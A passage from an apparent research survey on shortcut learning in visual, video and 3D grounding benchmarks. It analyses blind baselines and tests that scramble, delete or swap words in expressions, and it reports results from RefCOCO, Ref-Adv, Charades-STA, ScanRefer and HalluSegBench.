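| Test set | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, expression | "the one" | Difference | InternVL-3-14B, expression | "the one" | Difference |
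|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 92.7 | 35.1 | 57.6 | 92.0 | 35.9 | 56.1 |
| RefCOCO+ | 88.9 | 39.4 | 49.5 | 87.6 | 38.0 | 49.6 |
| RefCOCOg | 89.9 | 38.3 | 51.6 | 88.5 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Ref-Adv 2026 | 58.3 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 52.3 | 22.8 | 29.5 |

Qwen's score of 35.1% on RefCOCO's validation and test portions is close to the most that any model could get while ignoring the expression. That ceiling is the number of photographs divided by the number of targets, 3,000 / 7,596, or 39.5%, and Qwen reaches nearly nine tenths of it. On Ref-Adv 2026, which has 5,000 targets in 2,833 images, the ceiling is 56.7%, and Qwen reaches less than four tenths of it.

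Ref-Adv 2026 has at least two distractors per target and about four on average, so picking at random among objects of the target's category would be correct between 20% and 33% of the time. Qwen scores 21.4% when the expression is replaced with "the one", so without the expression it does no better than this kind of guessing.

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ have largely the same photographs and targets, and this test used the same prompt for both, so Qwen's two scores should be almost equal. They are 4.3 points apart, and 39.4% is practically at the ceiling. Differences in the number of expressions per target or randomness in the model's answers could account for some of this. Either way, a gap of three or four points between two "the one" scores shouldn't be read as evidence of anything.

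The differences in the table measure only how many points a model loses when the expression is withheld. Qwen loses 57.6 points on RefCOCO, so it does not ignore the expression there. But the noun alone may be enough to earn many of those points, and a model that read only the noun would show the same drop as one that read the whole phrase. Tests that remove or scramble part of the expression can distinguish the two.

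The subtraction also can't show that the other 35.1 points came from a shortcut. If the model marks the same man for "the one" and for "the man with the black umbrella", it may still have processed every word of the longer expression.

Qwen may get a few items right with "the one" but wrong with the real expression, in which case the difference between the two scores understates the share of items it gets right only with the expression. On RefCOCO, it gets 7.3% of items wrong with the expression, so such items can account for at most 7.3 points of the blind score, and the share lies between 57.6% and 64.9%. On Ref-Adv 2026, where it gets far more items wrong, the range is much wider, from 36.9% to 58.3%. Publishing the result for each item under both conditions would give the exact share without further experiments.

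Qwen gains 57.6 points from the expression on RefCOCO and 36.9 on Ref-Adv 2026, but this doesn't mean that RefCOCO tests language better. The gain is smaller on Ref-Adv because Qwen does badly there even with the full expression. The gains are easier to compare as a share of the points available above the blind score (the score without the expression), which are 64.9 on RefCOCO and 78.6 on Ref-Adv 2026. That share is 89% on RefCOCO and 47% on Ref-Adv 2026. The models therefore have much more left to gain from the words on Ref-Adv 2026, though these percentages don't show whether they fail at reading the phrase or at finding what it describes.

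Qwen scores 58.3% on Ref-Adv when the prompt asks it to reason in writing first, and 54.1% without that step. If the test with "the one" as the expression was run without written reasoning, the fair difference is 32.7 points, not 36.9.

### Video: guessing the time from the sentence

In video grounding, the model receives a video and a sentence such as "a person opens the door" and returns the start and end of a time span. IoU works as it does for boxes, with time in place of area. The usual score, R@1 at an IoU of 0.5, is the equivalent of Acc@0.5 for time spans. A time span is much easier to guess than a box because it has only one dimension. If a person opens a door in the first 7 seconds of a 30-second video, a model that always predicts "0 to 6 seconds" gets an IoU of 6/7, about 0.86.

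Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, found that a random start and end time is right 10.77% of the time on Charades-STA and 13.57% of the time on ActivityNet Captions, the two main datasets. Charades-STA has 9,848 videos of people acting out short scripts at home. ActivityNet Captions has 19,209 YouTube videos, which annotators originally described from start to finish for a captioning task.

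In Charades-STA, the true spans tend to start at the very beginning of the video and last about a fifth of it, and the verb in the sentence makes them easier to predict. Spans for "open" tend to fall near the start and spans for "leave" near the end, probably because people in scripted scenes come in through a door and go out again. Thirty verbs cover 93.2% of all verb uses in the dataset, so a table of typical spans for those verbs would capture most of this shortcut.

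Otani and colleagues built three baselines that never receive the video. One draws 100 spans from the distribution of training spans and returns the most probable. Another does the same with the distribution for the first verb in the sentence. The third, Blind-TAN, is a trained network that reads the whole sentence and uses a learned table of positions in place of the video features. On Charades-STA, the verb baseline beat several trained models that did receive the video, including CTRL, ACRN and ABLR. On ActivityNet Captions, whose sentences are longer and contain 2.2 verbs on average, the two simple baselines fell behind, but Blind-TAN came close to the best published model.

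One test of whether trained models rely on the sentence rather than the video cuts each test video into short segments and shuffles them, leaving the correct answers unchanged. A model that relies on the video should then do badly. SCDM, the strongest model on Charades-STA, lost much of its score on that dataset, but on ActivityNet Captions it scored about the same with shuffled videos as with intact ones. The score of 2D-TAN, the strongest model on ActivityNet Captions, hardly changed on either dataset, and 67.9% of its answers on ActivityNet Captions stayed exactly the same after shuffling.

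People did no better than the models when scored against the original annotations. Otani and colleagues had five new annotators mark each of about 2,300 test items. On Charades-STA, a randomly chosen new annotator matched the original span 42.8% of the time, against 51.7% for SCDM. When the team instead scored everyone against the new span that agreed best with those of the other new annotators, people reached 66.8%, SCDM 34.5% and the verb baseline 18.7%. Part of the models' apparent skill came from predicting the original annotators' habits.

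In *Learning Sample Importance for Cross-Scenario Video Temporal Grounding*, Bao and Mu (2022) tested trained models with the sentence blanked out and the video kept. On ActivityNet Captions, 2D-TAN fell from 44.51% to 27.56%, still about twice the 13.99% of a random guess in their set-up. They also trained a video-only model on the same dataset and tested it on Charades-STA. The preferences it had learned did not transfer, and it scored 6.68%, below the 11.88% of a random guess.

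In *Towards Debiasing Temporal Sentence Grounding in Video*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) retrained their models without one input and tested them on Charades-CD and ActivityNet-CD. These are reorganised versions of two existing datasets, described by Lan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) in *A Closer Look at Debiased Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*. Lan, Yuan and colleagues pooled the items of each dataset, estimated how common each combination of start and end times was, and set aside the rarest 20% as a shifted test set. They then moved items so that no video appeared in both the shifted test set and the remaining data. A second, smaller test set has the same distribution of start and end times as the training data. Verbs are about equally frequent in all parts, but each verb goes with different times in the shifted set.

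Lan and colleagues also changed the score, because long true spans are easy to hit by accident. (In ActivityNet Captions, 40% of the sentences describe more than 30% of the video.) Their discounted score multiplies each hit by two factors, one minus the error in the start and one minus the error in the end, with both errors as fractions of the video's length. These are the results at an IoU of 0.5:

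| Method | Charades-CD, familiar positions | Charades-CD, shifted | ActivityNet-CD, familiar positions | ActivityNet-CD, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler of training positions | 16.87 | 5.04 | 19.81 | 0.26 |
| Always the whole video | 0.00 | 0.06 | 20.05 | 0.00 |
| CTRL | 29.80 | 30.73 | 11.27 | 7.89 |
| 2D-TAN | 46.48 | 28.18 | 40.87 | 18.86 |
| SCDM | 47.36 | 41.60 | 35.15 | 19.14 |

One baseline samples a span from the positions seen in training, without using the video or the sentence. It beats CTRL on the ActivityNet-CD test set where positions resemble those in training, as does always returning the whole video. Both baselines score much lower on the test set with shifted positions, as expected, and 2D-TAN loses more than half of its score there.

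CTRL is an exception. It cuts the video into overlapping windows and compares each one with the sentence separately, so it has little information about where a window lies, and it does equally well on both Charades-CD test sets. But it loses about 30% of its score on ActivityNet-CD. Lan and colleagues assigned every item whose span covers more than half of the video to the training data, so the spans in the shifted set are shorter and harder for any model to locate. Part of 2D-TAN's fall on ActivityNet-CD must have the same cause, so Charades-CD gives cleaner evidence about position shortcuts.

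Zhang and colleagues' results from blind models fit this reading. With familiar positions in Charades-CD, a sentence-only model scored 29.65% at an IoU of 0.5, a video-only model 30.38% and the full model, VSLNet, 60.51%. On the set with shifted positions, they scored 15.17%, 16.71% and 48.18%. VSLNet lost 12.3 points and the video-only model lost 13.7, so VSLNet's lead stayed at about 30 points. VSLNet seems to have lost roughly the accuracy it got from the position shortcut and kept what it got from matching the sentence to the video, though the similar losses could be a coincidence.

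Specialist models trained on these datasets had not closed the gap by 2025. In *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on lengthened and shortened copies of the videos to vary the positions. It has the best discounted scores in their comparison, but its score still drops from 58.74 to 44.61 on Charades-CD and from 46.91 to 25.89 on ActivityNet-CD.

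Researchers still use the shifted sets to test multimodal models. *Enrich and Detect* (2025) reports results on the shifted part of Charades-CD. *Universal Video Temporal Grounding with Generative Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2025) moves the events in Charades-STA videos to random positions and compares how much of its score each model keeps. That paper's own model kept a larger share than the other multimodal models tested.

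Flawed annotations in the older benchmarks are a growing problem for all these tests. *TimeLens* (2025) had annotators check and correct Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and a third benchmark, QVHighlights. In Charades-STA, 20.6% of the items nearly duplicated another sentence about the same video, and 34.9% had inaccurate time spans. Some sentences also gave away the answer, such as "ending credits", which a model can place near the end of a video without processing any frames.

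The corrections changed the ranking of models. On the original benchmarks, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro scored poorly and several open models scored well. On the corrected Charades-STA, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 61.1% at an IoU of 0.5 and the open Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 37.8%. Models trained on data of this kind may have learned the annotators' habits, which would have raised their old scores. But cleaning changes the sentences, the spans and the mix of items at once, so the reversal can't show how much of the old advantage came from position. Running a baseline that samples its answers from the positions in the training data on both versions would help answer that.

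A model that scores very low may still be able to locate events in a video. Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026), in *Your VLM Already Knows When*, asked strong multimodal models for timestamps and got as little as 3.8% on Charades-STA at an IoU of 0.5. That is well below the 10.77% that Otani and colleagues measured for a random guess, so a model at this level gains nothing from the positions where the dataset's events most often occur. The team then asked the same unchanged models yes-or-no questions about successive parts of the video and ranked the parts by the probability of the answer, which raised scores by 28 to 50 points. The best result was 56.8%, with no training on time spans, so shortcuts learned from Charades-STA's positions are unlikely to explain it.

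### 3D scenes

The clearest blind tests for 3D scenes concern question answering, not grounding. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Understand 3D Spatial Relationships?*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models that take a scanned room as input along with text. Each item in their main benchmark, SQA3D, gives an observer's position and a question such as "What is on my right?", which is answered with a word or short phrase. The team fine-tuned each model a second time on only the text of the questions and answers, without the room.

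The models could get most of their score from the text alone. LEO answered 52.2% of the SQA3D questions correctly with the scene and 50.6% without it. On the ScanQA benchmark, it did slightly better without the scene (33.0% against 32.3%). Chat-Scene benefited more from the scene, scoring 57.2% with it and 51.4% without it. The wording of some questions is almost enough to answer them. For example, if a question asks about a black rectangular object on a wall, "TV" is a plausible answer for almost any indoor scene.

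Ma and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models and its blind twin both answered correctly, along with every remaining question that GPT-4o-mini could answer from the text. On the remaining questions, LEO scored 19.1% and its blind twin 13.6%. Their scores were bound to fall sharply, because the filter removed questions they had answered correctly. GPT4Scene was not used in the filtering, so its fall from 63.3% to 36.9% is better evidence of shortcuts. Even that fall probably overstates their role, since questions that are easy for three models tend to be easy for a fourth, whether or not it uses the scene.

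These results don't carry over directly to grounding. An answer such as "TV" can be right in hundreds of rooms, but a model that isn't given the scene has little information for placing a 3D box, which is specific to one room. The useful blind test for 3D grounding therefore withholds the expression and keeps the scene. Ma and colleagues report similar shortcut learning in 3D grounding but give no figures.

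The standard 3D grounding benchmark offers an indirect measure. ScanRefer has 51,500 referring expressions for objects in 800 scanned rooms, and researchers report its scores separately for "unique" and "multiple" targets. *Language-Assisted 3D Feature Learning for Semantic Scene Understanding* (2022) describes a unique target as the only object of its class in the scene. For those targets, a model needs only the noun. *Zero-Shot 3D Visual Grounding from Vision-Language Models* (2025) lists Acc@0.5 results for a series of trained models. The original ScanRefer model scored 46.2 on unique targets and 21.3 on multiple ones, and 3D-VisTA (2023) scored 75.1 and 39.1.

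The share of unique targets, u, can be calculated from the overall scores. For 3D-VisTA, which scores 45.8 overall, 75.1u + 39.1(1 − u) = 45.8, so u is about 19%. The older model's figures, with an overall score of 26.1, give the same share. The noun alone therefore identifies the target in only about a fifth of the items. But a model that used only the noun would still pick the right chair half the time in a room with two chairs, so the gap between scores on unique and non-unique targets doesn't measure how much the rest of the expression contributes.

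The missing test would be easy to run. With the room unchanged, "the chair next to the window, facing the desk" would be shortened to "the chair" in one run and "the one" in another. On the "multiple" targets, which share a room with other objects of their class, the difference in accuracy between the full expression and "the chair" would show how much the words after the noun help a 3D model.

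## Testing with the expression shuffled, shortened or swapped

Researchers test whether a model uses the full expression or just matches one noun by keeping the photograph and changing the expression. They shuffle its words, delete some of them, or substitute an expression for a different object in the same photograph. A model that understands the expression should respond differently to each change and should sometimes do badly, so a drop in score means little without knowing how large it should be.

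### Scrambling the words

In the street photograph, shuffling might turn "the man holding the red umbrella" into "red man the umbrella holding the". Only one man has a red umbrella, so a model that understands the words should still mark him. But "the dog to the left of the man" and "the man to the left of the dog" contain the same words, so once they are shuffled even a perfect reader has to guess whether the target is the dog or the man. How far a good model's score should fall therefore depends on how many expressions in the dataset become ambiguous when shuffled.

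Cirik and colleagues ran this test on RefCOCOg with CMN and a second model, LSTM+CNN-MIL, which also models relations between objects. They retrained both from scratch on scrambled expressions and tested them on scrambled expressions. CMN fell from 70.5% to 67.5%, and LSTM+CNN-MIL fell from 68.4% to 63.0%. Akula and colleagues later took models trained on normal expressions and changed only the test expressions. In one condition, they kept only the nouns and adjectives.

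| Model | Normal | Scrambled | Nouns and adjectives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | 69.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| GroundNet | 65.8 | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| MattNet | 78.5 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| ViLBERT | 83.6 | 71.4 | 73.6 |

CMN lost three points when the expressions were scrambled, whether or not it had trained on scrambled text. Either the model can't use word order or RefCOCOg seldom requires it, and model scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

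Akula and colleagues therefore gave the scrambled expressions to people. Five Mechanical Turk workers saw each of the 9,602 test items with every object boxed, about eight boxes per photograph, and picked the object they thought the words described. If at least three chose the right box, the item went into a set called Ref-Easy, which holds 8,034 items, or 83.7%. The other 1,568 items form Ref-Hard. "The larger of two giraffes" is in Ref-Easy, while "The blue bike behind the red car" is in Ref-Hard.

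The 83.7% probably overestimates how often the words are enough without their order, because people can get some items right by guessing. If the scrambled words leave two candidates and five people guess independently, at least three of them will be right half the time. With three candidates, this happens 21% of the time. If every item that needs word order left two candidates, Ref-Hard would contain only half of them, and the real share of such items would be about 33%. With three candidates, the real share would be about 21%. Even at 33%, about two thirds of RefCOCOg would not need word order.

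The human results also help in judging the models' drops in accuracy. On normal expressions, people found the target in 98% of a sample from Ref-Easy and 95% of a sample from Ref-Hard, so scrambling lowered their accuracy by about 14 points overall. A three-point drop for a model is therefore less damning than it would be if people had lost nearly all their accuracy, and it mostly reflects how easy the dataset is. It is still evidence against CMN and MattNet, which lost only about a fifth as much as people did.

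ViLBERT's 12.2-point loss is close to the human figure, but the results for each set suggest that little of it comes from using word order as people do. On samples of 1,500 expressions, scrambling made ViLBERT fall 11.3 points on Ref-Easy (86.4 to 75.1) and 21.6 on Ref-Hard (72.7 to 51.1). People could still solve the scrambled Ref-Easy items, so the words still held the information needed. ViLBERT did worse on them either because it had never trained on text like this or because it depended on word order where it didn't need to. If strange input also lowered its Ref-Hard score by 11.3 points, lost information would explain the remaining 10 or so. Ref-Hard is less than a sixth of the test set, so those 10 points would account for under two points of ViLBERT's overall drop.

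The opposite problem is that a strong language model might put the words back in order before looking for the object. The evidence on whether models can do this is mixed and indirect. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reports that GPT-4 removed 95% of the errors from thoroughly scrambled sentences, but the letters were scrambled inside words. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang and He (2026) tested twelve models on fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one correct order, and the models often restored fewer than 35% of them. Researchers can check this directly by asking the model they are testing to restore the shuffled expressions without the photograph.

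### Points lost and share lost

Dong and colleagues repeated the scrambling test on current multimodal models, changing the expressions only at test time. They compared the RefCOCO family with Ref-Adv 2026.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, normal | Scrambled | Points lost | Share lost | InternVL-3-14B, points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 92.7 | 82.8 | 9.9 | 11% | 7.3 | 8% |
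| RefCOCO+ | 88.9 | 78.2 | 10.7 | 12% | 6.6 | 8% |
| RefCOCOg | 89.9 | 75.3 | 14.6 | 16% | 13.6 | 15% |
| Ref-Adv 2026 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.8 | 29% | 13.7 | 26% |

"Share lost" is the drop divided by the normal score. Scrambling lowers InternVL's score by about the same number of points on RefCOCOg (13.6) and Ref-Adv 2026 (13.7), but its normal score is 88.5% on RefCOCOg and only 52.3% on Ref-Adv. Since scrambling can't lower the score on items the model already gets wrong, the share lost is a better comparison. It is 15% on RefCOCOg and 26% on Ref-Adv, which suggests that Ref-Adv depends more on word order.

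Points lost measure how much of a benchmark score depends on word order. The share of the score lost is a better guide to whether the items require word order, at least when models start from very different scores. Models get some answers right without using the expression, so one can also divide the points lost by the gap between the normal score and the score when "the one" replaces every expression. Scrambling removes 28% of that gap for Qwen on RefCOCOg and 46% on Ref-Adv 2026.

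All three calculations leave out the human control. Qwen and InternVL lose about as much on RefCOCOg as people did, as expected of models that use word order where they need it, although ViLBERT's results show that a similar drop can have another cause. Scrambling rarely changes the meaning of expressions as short as RefCOCO's, so Qwen's loss of 9.9 points there is hard to explain unless the odd word order itself confuses the model. Dong and colleagues give no human score for the scrambled Ref-Adv expressions, so it is unclear how much of the 16.8 points a perfect reader would also lose.

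### Deleting words

Suppose an image shows three men, two of them holding umbrellas, only one of which is red. A model that understands "the man holding the red umbrella" should still find him if "holding" is deleted. Without "red", the phrase fits two men, so even the best model would be right only half the time. If only "the man" is left, the phrase fits all three. A deletion test is therefore informative only if the tester knows which words are needed to identify the target.

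Cirik and colleagues retrained both of their models on RefCOCOg expressions cut down to certain word classes, and tested them on expressions cut down in the same way.

| What the model receives with the boxes | CMN | LSTM+CNN-MIL |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 41.1 | not tested |
| Image and adjectives | 58.5 | 53.3 |
| Image and nouns | 64.2 | 59.7 |
| Image, nouns and adjectives | 68.7 | 64.4 |
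| Image and whole expression | 70.5 | 68.4 |

The expression raises CMN's score from 41.1 to 70.5, a gain of 29.4 points. Nouns alone provide 23.1 of those points, or 79%, and nouns with adjectives provide 94%. The verbs and prepositions that state a relation add less than two points, although CMN was designed to use them. These figures may underestimate what nouns and adjectives can contribute, because the team didn't retune the training settings for the shortened expressions.

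Deleting the relation words did less harm than scrambling, both here and for all four models that Akula and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that deletion keeps the remaining words in order. "The man beside the horse" becomes "man horse", and a model can still learn to look for the man because English usually names the target first. Keeping only nouns and adjectives therefore removes the stated relation but leaves a strong clue to the target.

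The opposite test removes the noun and keeps the rest. *PanoGrounder* (2025) reports such a test on ScanRefer, in which a language model rewrote each expression in four ways and the 3D models received the true outlines of all objects. The specialist model 3D-VisTA scored 57.2% on the original expressions, 52.9% on paraphrases and 28.5% when the word "object" replaced the target's noun. Part of that drop is reasonable, because "the object next to the window" may fit both a chair and a desk. Another version also removed the noun but added a description of what the object is for. People can usually tell that an object someone sits on is a chair, yet 3D-VisTA scored only 28.3%, no better than with "object". It seems to depend on the noun itself. Adding the same kind of description to the full expression also lowered its score, to 50.4%.

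### Deleting one descriptor

Dong and colleagues checked their own benchmark, Ref-Adv 2026, by deleting descriptors, which are single details in an expression such as "in a blue jacket" or "second from the left". The language model Qwen2.5-72B listed the descriptors in each expression, deleted one at random and rewrote the expression without it. If a grounding model still finds the target, it did not need the missing descriptor. Ref-Adv 2026 is meant to contain only necessary descriptors, so deleting one should lower the score much more there than on RefCOCOg.

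| Test set | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, normal | One descriptor deleted | Points lost | Share lost | InternVL-3-14B, points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 92.7 | 88.0 | 4.7 | 5% | 4.9 | 5% |
| RefCOCO+ | 88.9 | 83.6 | 5.3 | 6% | 5.2 | 6% |
| RefCOCOg | 89.9 | 85.3 | 4.6 | 5% | 4.7 | 5% |
| Ref-Adv 2026 | 58.3 | 51.9 | 6.4 | 11% | 7.1 | 14% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that Ref-Adv has "far fewer grounding shortcuts" than the other sets. Accuracy falls more on Ref-Adv than on RefCOCOg, but only by 1.8 points for Qwen and 2.4 for InternVL. The relative losses support the conclusion better, since both models lose more than twice as large a share of their correct answers on Ref-Adv as on RefCOCOg.

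Both measures are far from what we would expect if every descriptor were necessary. Deleting one would then leave an expression that fits the target and at least one other object, so a model could be right at most about half the time. Qwen's score would fall by about 29 points, from 58.3% to around 29%, but it fell by only 6.4. Qwen's bias toward certain objects can't explain why it kept finding the target, because that bias gave it no advantage on Ref-Adv in the test with "the one", so the remaining descriptors must have been enough in most cases.

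The real loss may be even smaller. If the runs with a missing descriptor did not include written reasoning, they should be compared with Qwen's 54.1% rather than its 58.3%, which makes the loss 2.2 points, less than on RefCOCOg.

Ref-Adv 2026 probably contains unnecessary descriptors because of how it was built. GPT-4o wrote most of the expressions, and its instructions allowed it to state one fact twice, as in "the one sitting rather than standing", where either half could be deleted without changing the meaning. Three people then checked that each expression was correct and unambiguous and that the photograph contained a hard distractor, but their task did not include checking that every detail was needed. The deletion test supports the claim that Ref-Adv 2026 has fewer unnecessary descriptors than the RefCOCO family, but not the claim that a model must use the whole expression to solve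 it.

A sharper version of the test would delete each descriptor in turn and have people judge whether the shortened phrase still fits only one object. When it fits more than one, a model should have to guess, so a model that keeps finding the target is using something other than the words.

### Swapping in an expression for another object

In a swap test, the photograph stays the same and the expression changes to one that describes another object in it. If "the man holding the black umbrella" is replaced with a description of the other man, a model that understands the expression should move its box to him. Unlike scrambling and deletion, a swap leaves a normal, complete expression with exactly one right answer, so a good model's accuracy should not drop.

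Akula and colleagues built Ref-Adv 2020 from Ref-Hard. For each item, they took the wrong object that people had chosen most often when the words were scrambled. Three workers each wrote a new expression for that object, keeping at least three of the original nouns and adjectives. For example, "The glass of water next to the saucer with the cup on it" became "The cup on the saucer, next to the glass of water". Three more workers then tried to find the object, and the team kept an expression only if at least two succeeded. The dataset has 3,704 expressions for 976 photographs, and people found the target in 96 of 100 sampled items.

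| Model | RefCOCOg test | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.80 | 67.11 | 54.47 | 42.90 |
| CMN | 69.40 | 69.55 | 68.63 | 49.50 |
| MattNet | 78.51 | 80.96 | 65.94 | 54.64 |
| ViLBERT | 83.63 | 85.93 | 72.00 | 70.90 |

All four models were trained on normal RefCOCOg expressions and chose among the ground-truth boxes. Their overall scores mostly reflect Ref-Easy, which makes up five sixths of the test set.

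CMN does almost as well on Ref-Hard as on Ref-Easy, so on those two sets it appears to cope with word order. On Ref-Adv 2020 it drops by 19 points, although the photographs come from Ref-Hard, the expressions share many words with it and people find both sets about equally easy. The rewritten expressions also describe the objects people tended to pick when shown scrambled words. A model that ignored word order but otherwise chose as people do should therefore score higher on them than on the originals. Three of the four models score much lower, which suggests that regularities in the RefCOCOg training data were helping them on Ref-Hard.

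The last two columns also give a rough check on whether a model changes its answer when the expression is rewritten. A model that returned the same box for both versions of an expression could be right on only one, so its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. ViLBERT's scores add up to 142.9%, so it must get both versions right at least about 43% of the time. The figure is at least 21% for MattNet and 18% for CMN. GroundNet's scores add up to 97.4%, which a model could get without ever changing its box. The check is approximate because some originals have more rewritten versions than others. Publishing the answers for each pair would allow an exact calculation.

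Researchers still use the set. *VIRO* (2026) describes a system that grounds expressions through explicit reasoning steps and reports about 64% on it. This is below ViLBERT's 2020 score, but ViLBERT had trained on RefCOCOg and received the true boxes.

### Models that follow the words and still choose wrongly

The best evidence that current models don't ignore the expression comes from a much larger swap test. In *InstanceBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested four segmentation models on photographs with at least four objects of the target's category. They replaced 1,370 expressions with ones written for another object of the same category in the same photograph. Depending on the model, 90.3% to 94.2% of the predicted masks moved towards the newly described object. The masks also fitted it well, with a mean IoU over all items of 77 to 81.

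A second test replaced each expression with only its category name, such as "person". Mean IoU fell by 37 to 45 points, more than half of each model's score. A model that relied on the noun and the most prominent person in the photograph would have lost little. Each photograph had four or more candidates, so a drop of about this size is expected when the words no longer identify the target.

These results rule out the simplest shortcut, in which a model reads only the noun and picks the object of that type it tends to favour. They are hard to reconcile with GroundNet's behaviour in 2020, and they come from far stronger models. But they don't show how well the models understand the expressions. The swapped items seem to be easy, since the four models' mean IoU on them is 12 to 20 points above their averages on the whole benchmark. It is close to their averages on the half of the benchmark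 that comes from COCO, whose photographs the models had trained on. On the other half, which comes from OpenImages, they average between 40 and 57. If most of the swaps came from COCO photographs, the 90% figure may be too high for unfamiliar photographs.

A model can also respond to every change in the words and still misinterpret the expression. For example, a model might mark the man who best matches the nouns and colours in an expression. If "the man holding the red umbrella" becomes "the man holding the black umbrella", its box moves to the correct man. But if the expression is "the man to the left of the man with the red umbrella", the model may mark the man with the red umbrella, because he best matches those words. This model passes most swap tests but fails whenever the target has to be found through a relation.

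The errors Li and colleagues counted follow this pattern. SAMTok, the model with the highest mean IoU on their benchmark, scores 78.8 when the target's own appearance or action identifies it. It scores 57.8 on ordinals such as "the second wine bottle from the left" and 52.1 when it must first find another object through that object's relation to something else. Four models still scored 10 to 26 points lower on ordinals than on superlatives like "leftmost" when the team matched the two for target size, category, expression length and number of similar objects, so smaller objects and longer phrases don't fully explain why ordinals are harder.

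On expressions that depend on relations, five models marked something other than the target in 73 to 81% of their failures. In more than half of the failures, they clearly marked another object of the same category. Poor outlines were less common. Asking the models to spell out the logic of the expression or to weigh the candidates first changed mean IoU by between −2.1 and +0.1 points, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from a badly worded prompt.

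Li and colleagues also changed the words while keeping the target. They wrote paraphrases, which use the same clue to identify the object, and alternatives, which use a different one, such as "the man nearest the car" instead of "the man with the red umbrella". Both still describe only the target, so a model that resolves the reference correctly should give the same answer each time. When eight models had each found the target from the original short expression, they found it again from a paraphrase 94 to 98% of the time, but from a different clue only 79 to 89% of the time.

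The alternative clue might simply be harder. To allow for that, the team calculated how closely success with one expression goes with success on the other, given how often each succeeds:

index = [P(both right) − P(first) × P(second)] / [min(P(first), P(second)) − P(first) × P(second)]

The index is 0 if success with one expression is unrelated to success with the other, and 1 if the two are as closely linked as their separate scores allow. In a hypothetical case, a model finds 80% of targets with the original expression and 70% with the alternative. It would get both right 56% of the time by chance and 70% of the time at most. If it gets both right 59% of the time, the index is 3/14, or about 0.21. The eight models scored 0.57 to 0.77 for paraphrases and 0.06 to 0.34 for different clues. Whether a model can find a man by his umbrella is therefore only weakly related to whether it can find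 the same man by where he stands. A model with one general ability to interpret referring expressions should show a stronger link, so these models look more like collections of separate skills, some of them weak.

Changing an expression's wording without changing its meaning can change which region a model selects. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) tested a system that picks among boxes proposed by an object detector, using six prompts on 263 photographs. The system chose different regions for "a person" and "a human" in 17% of the photographs. Some of those photographs show several people, and neither phrase specifies which one, so either choice would be acceptable. But the paper also describes cases with one clearly visible person in the centre where changing the prompt made the system select a different person or only part of a body.

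A model can also answer consistently and still be wrong. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) adds surrounding conversation to an instruction without changing what it asks for. The extra text made Grounding DINO, a widely used detector that takes text prompts, miss one of two sitting children. In the paper's two examples, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B answered equally well with and without the added text, but it missed a target every time. Counting how often a model's answer stays the same would rank the Qwen model above Grounding DINO, so consistency needs to be reported with accuracy on both versions.

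## Testing with the object replaced or absent

Swapping expressions shows whether a model's answer depends on the words, but not whether the model found the target by its own appearance or by the things around it. Testing that requires changing the picture. For example, a tester can erase the board from a photograph of a surfer, keep the wave and the crouching rider, and ask for "the surfboard". The right answer is to mark nothing. A model that recognises boards has nothing left to recognise, but if a model relies on a long flat shape under a person on a wave, most of those cues remain and it will probably mark something. This is the most direct test of reliance on co-occurrence, because it removes only the object and keeps its usual surroundings.

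The classic benchmarks have no items in which the described object is missing from the image. Researchers have made such items by replacing the object, erasing it, or writing expressions that match nothing in an unedited photograph.

### Replacing the object

HalluSegBench is the largest replacement test for grounding. Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) built it in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* from photographs in RefCOCO and a second collection whose questions describe objects indirectly, such as "item used for watering plants". A multimodal model wrote an instruction to change one object into another, and an image generator made the change inside the object's outline. People then reviewed the edits and discarded faulty ones. The benchmark has 3,673 pairs of original and edited pictures, including 1,340 test pairs from RefCOCO.

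Each pair gives four tests. In one example, the original shows a blue bus and the edited version a yellow taxi in its place.

| Picture | Expression | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "blue bus" | The bus |
| Original | "yellow taxi" | Nothing |
| Edited | "blue bus" | Nothing |
| Edited | "yellow taxi" | The taxi |

The two middle rows matter most. In both, the expression describes something absent from the image, but the tester changed the expression in one row and the image in the other.

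The benchmark's first measure, ΔIoU, is the model's IoU on the ordinary item (the bus, when asked for the bus) minus the IoU between the mask it draws in a mismatched test and the object in that place. Larger values are better. Suppose the model scores 0.80 on the bus. In the edited picture, a taxi covering 10,000 pixels replaces the bus, and the model, still asked for the bus, marks 8,000 of those pixels plus 1,000 pixels of road. The IoU with the taxi is 8,000 / 11,000, or 0.73, so ΔIoU is only 0.07.

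This measure has two weaknesses. If the model marks a parked van at the other end of the street instead, its overlap with the taxi is zero and ΔIoU is 0.80, the same as if it had marked nothing. ΔIoU also can't exceed the model's ordinary IoU, so a model that outlines objects badly scores low however reliably it abstains.

The Confusion Mask Score (CMS) covers the first gap. It divides the wrongly marked area into C, the part that lies on the object standing in that place, and N, the part that lies elsewhere. With M for the area of that object,

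CMS = (3 × C + N) / (3 × M)

The factor of 3 makes pixels on the object count three times as much as pixels elsewhere. Lower scores are better, and marking nothing scores 0. In the example, the mask on the taxi and the road scores (3 × 8,000 + 1,000) / (3 × 10,000) = 0.83, and a mask of 9,000 pixels on the van scores 0.30. Marking exactly the taxi scores 1. The score has no upper limit, so marking a whole 100,000-pixel picture would score 4, and a few very large masks can raise a model's average considerably.

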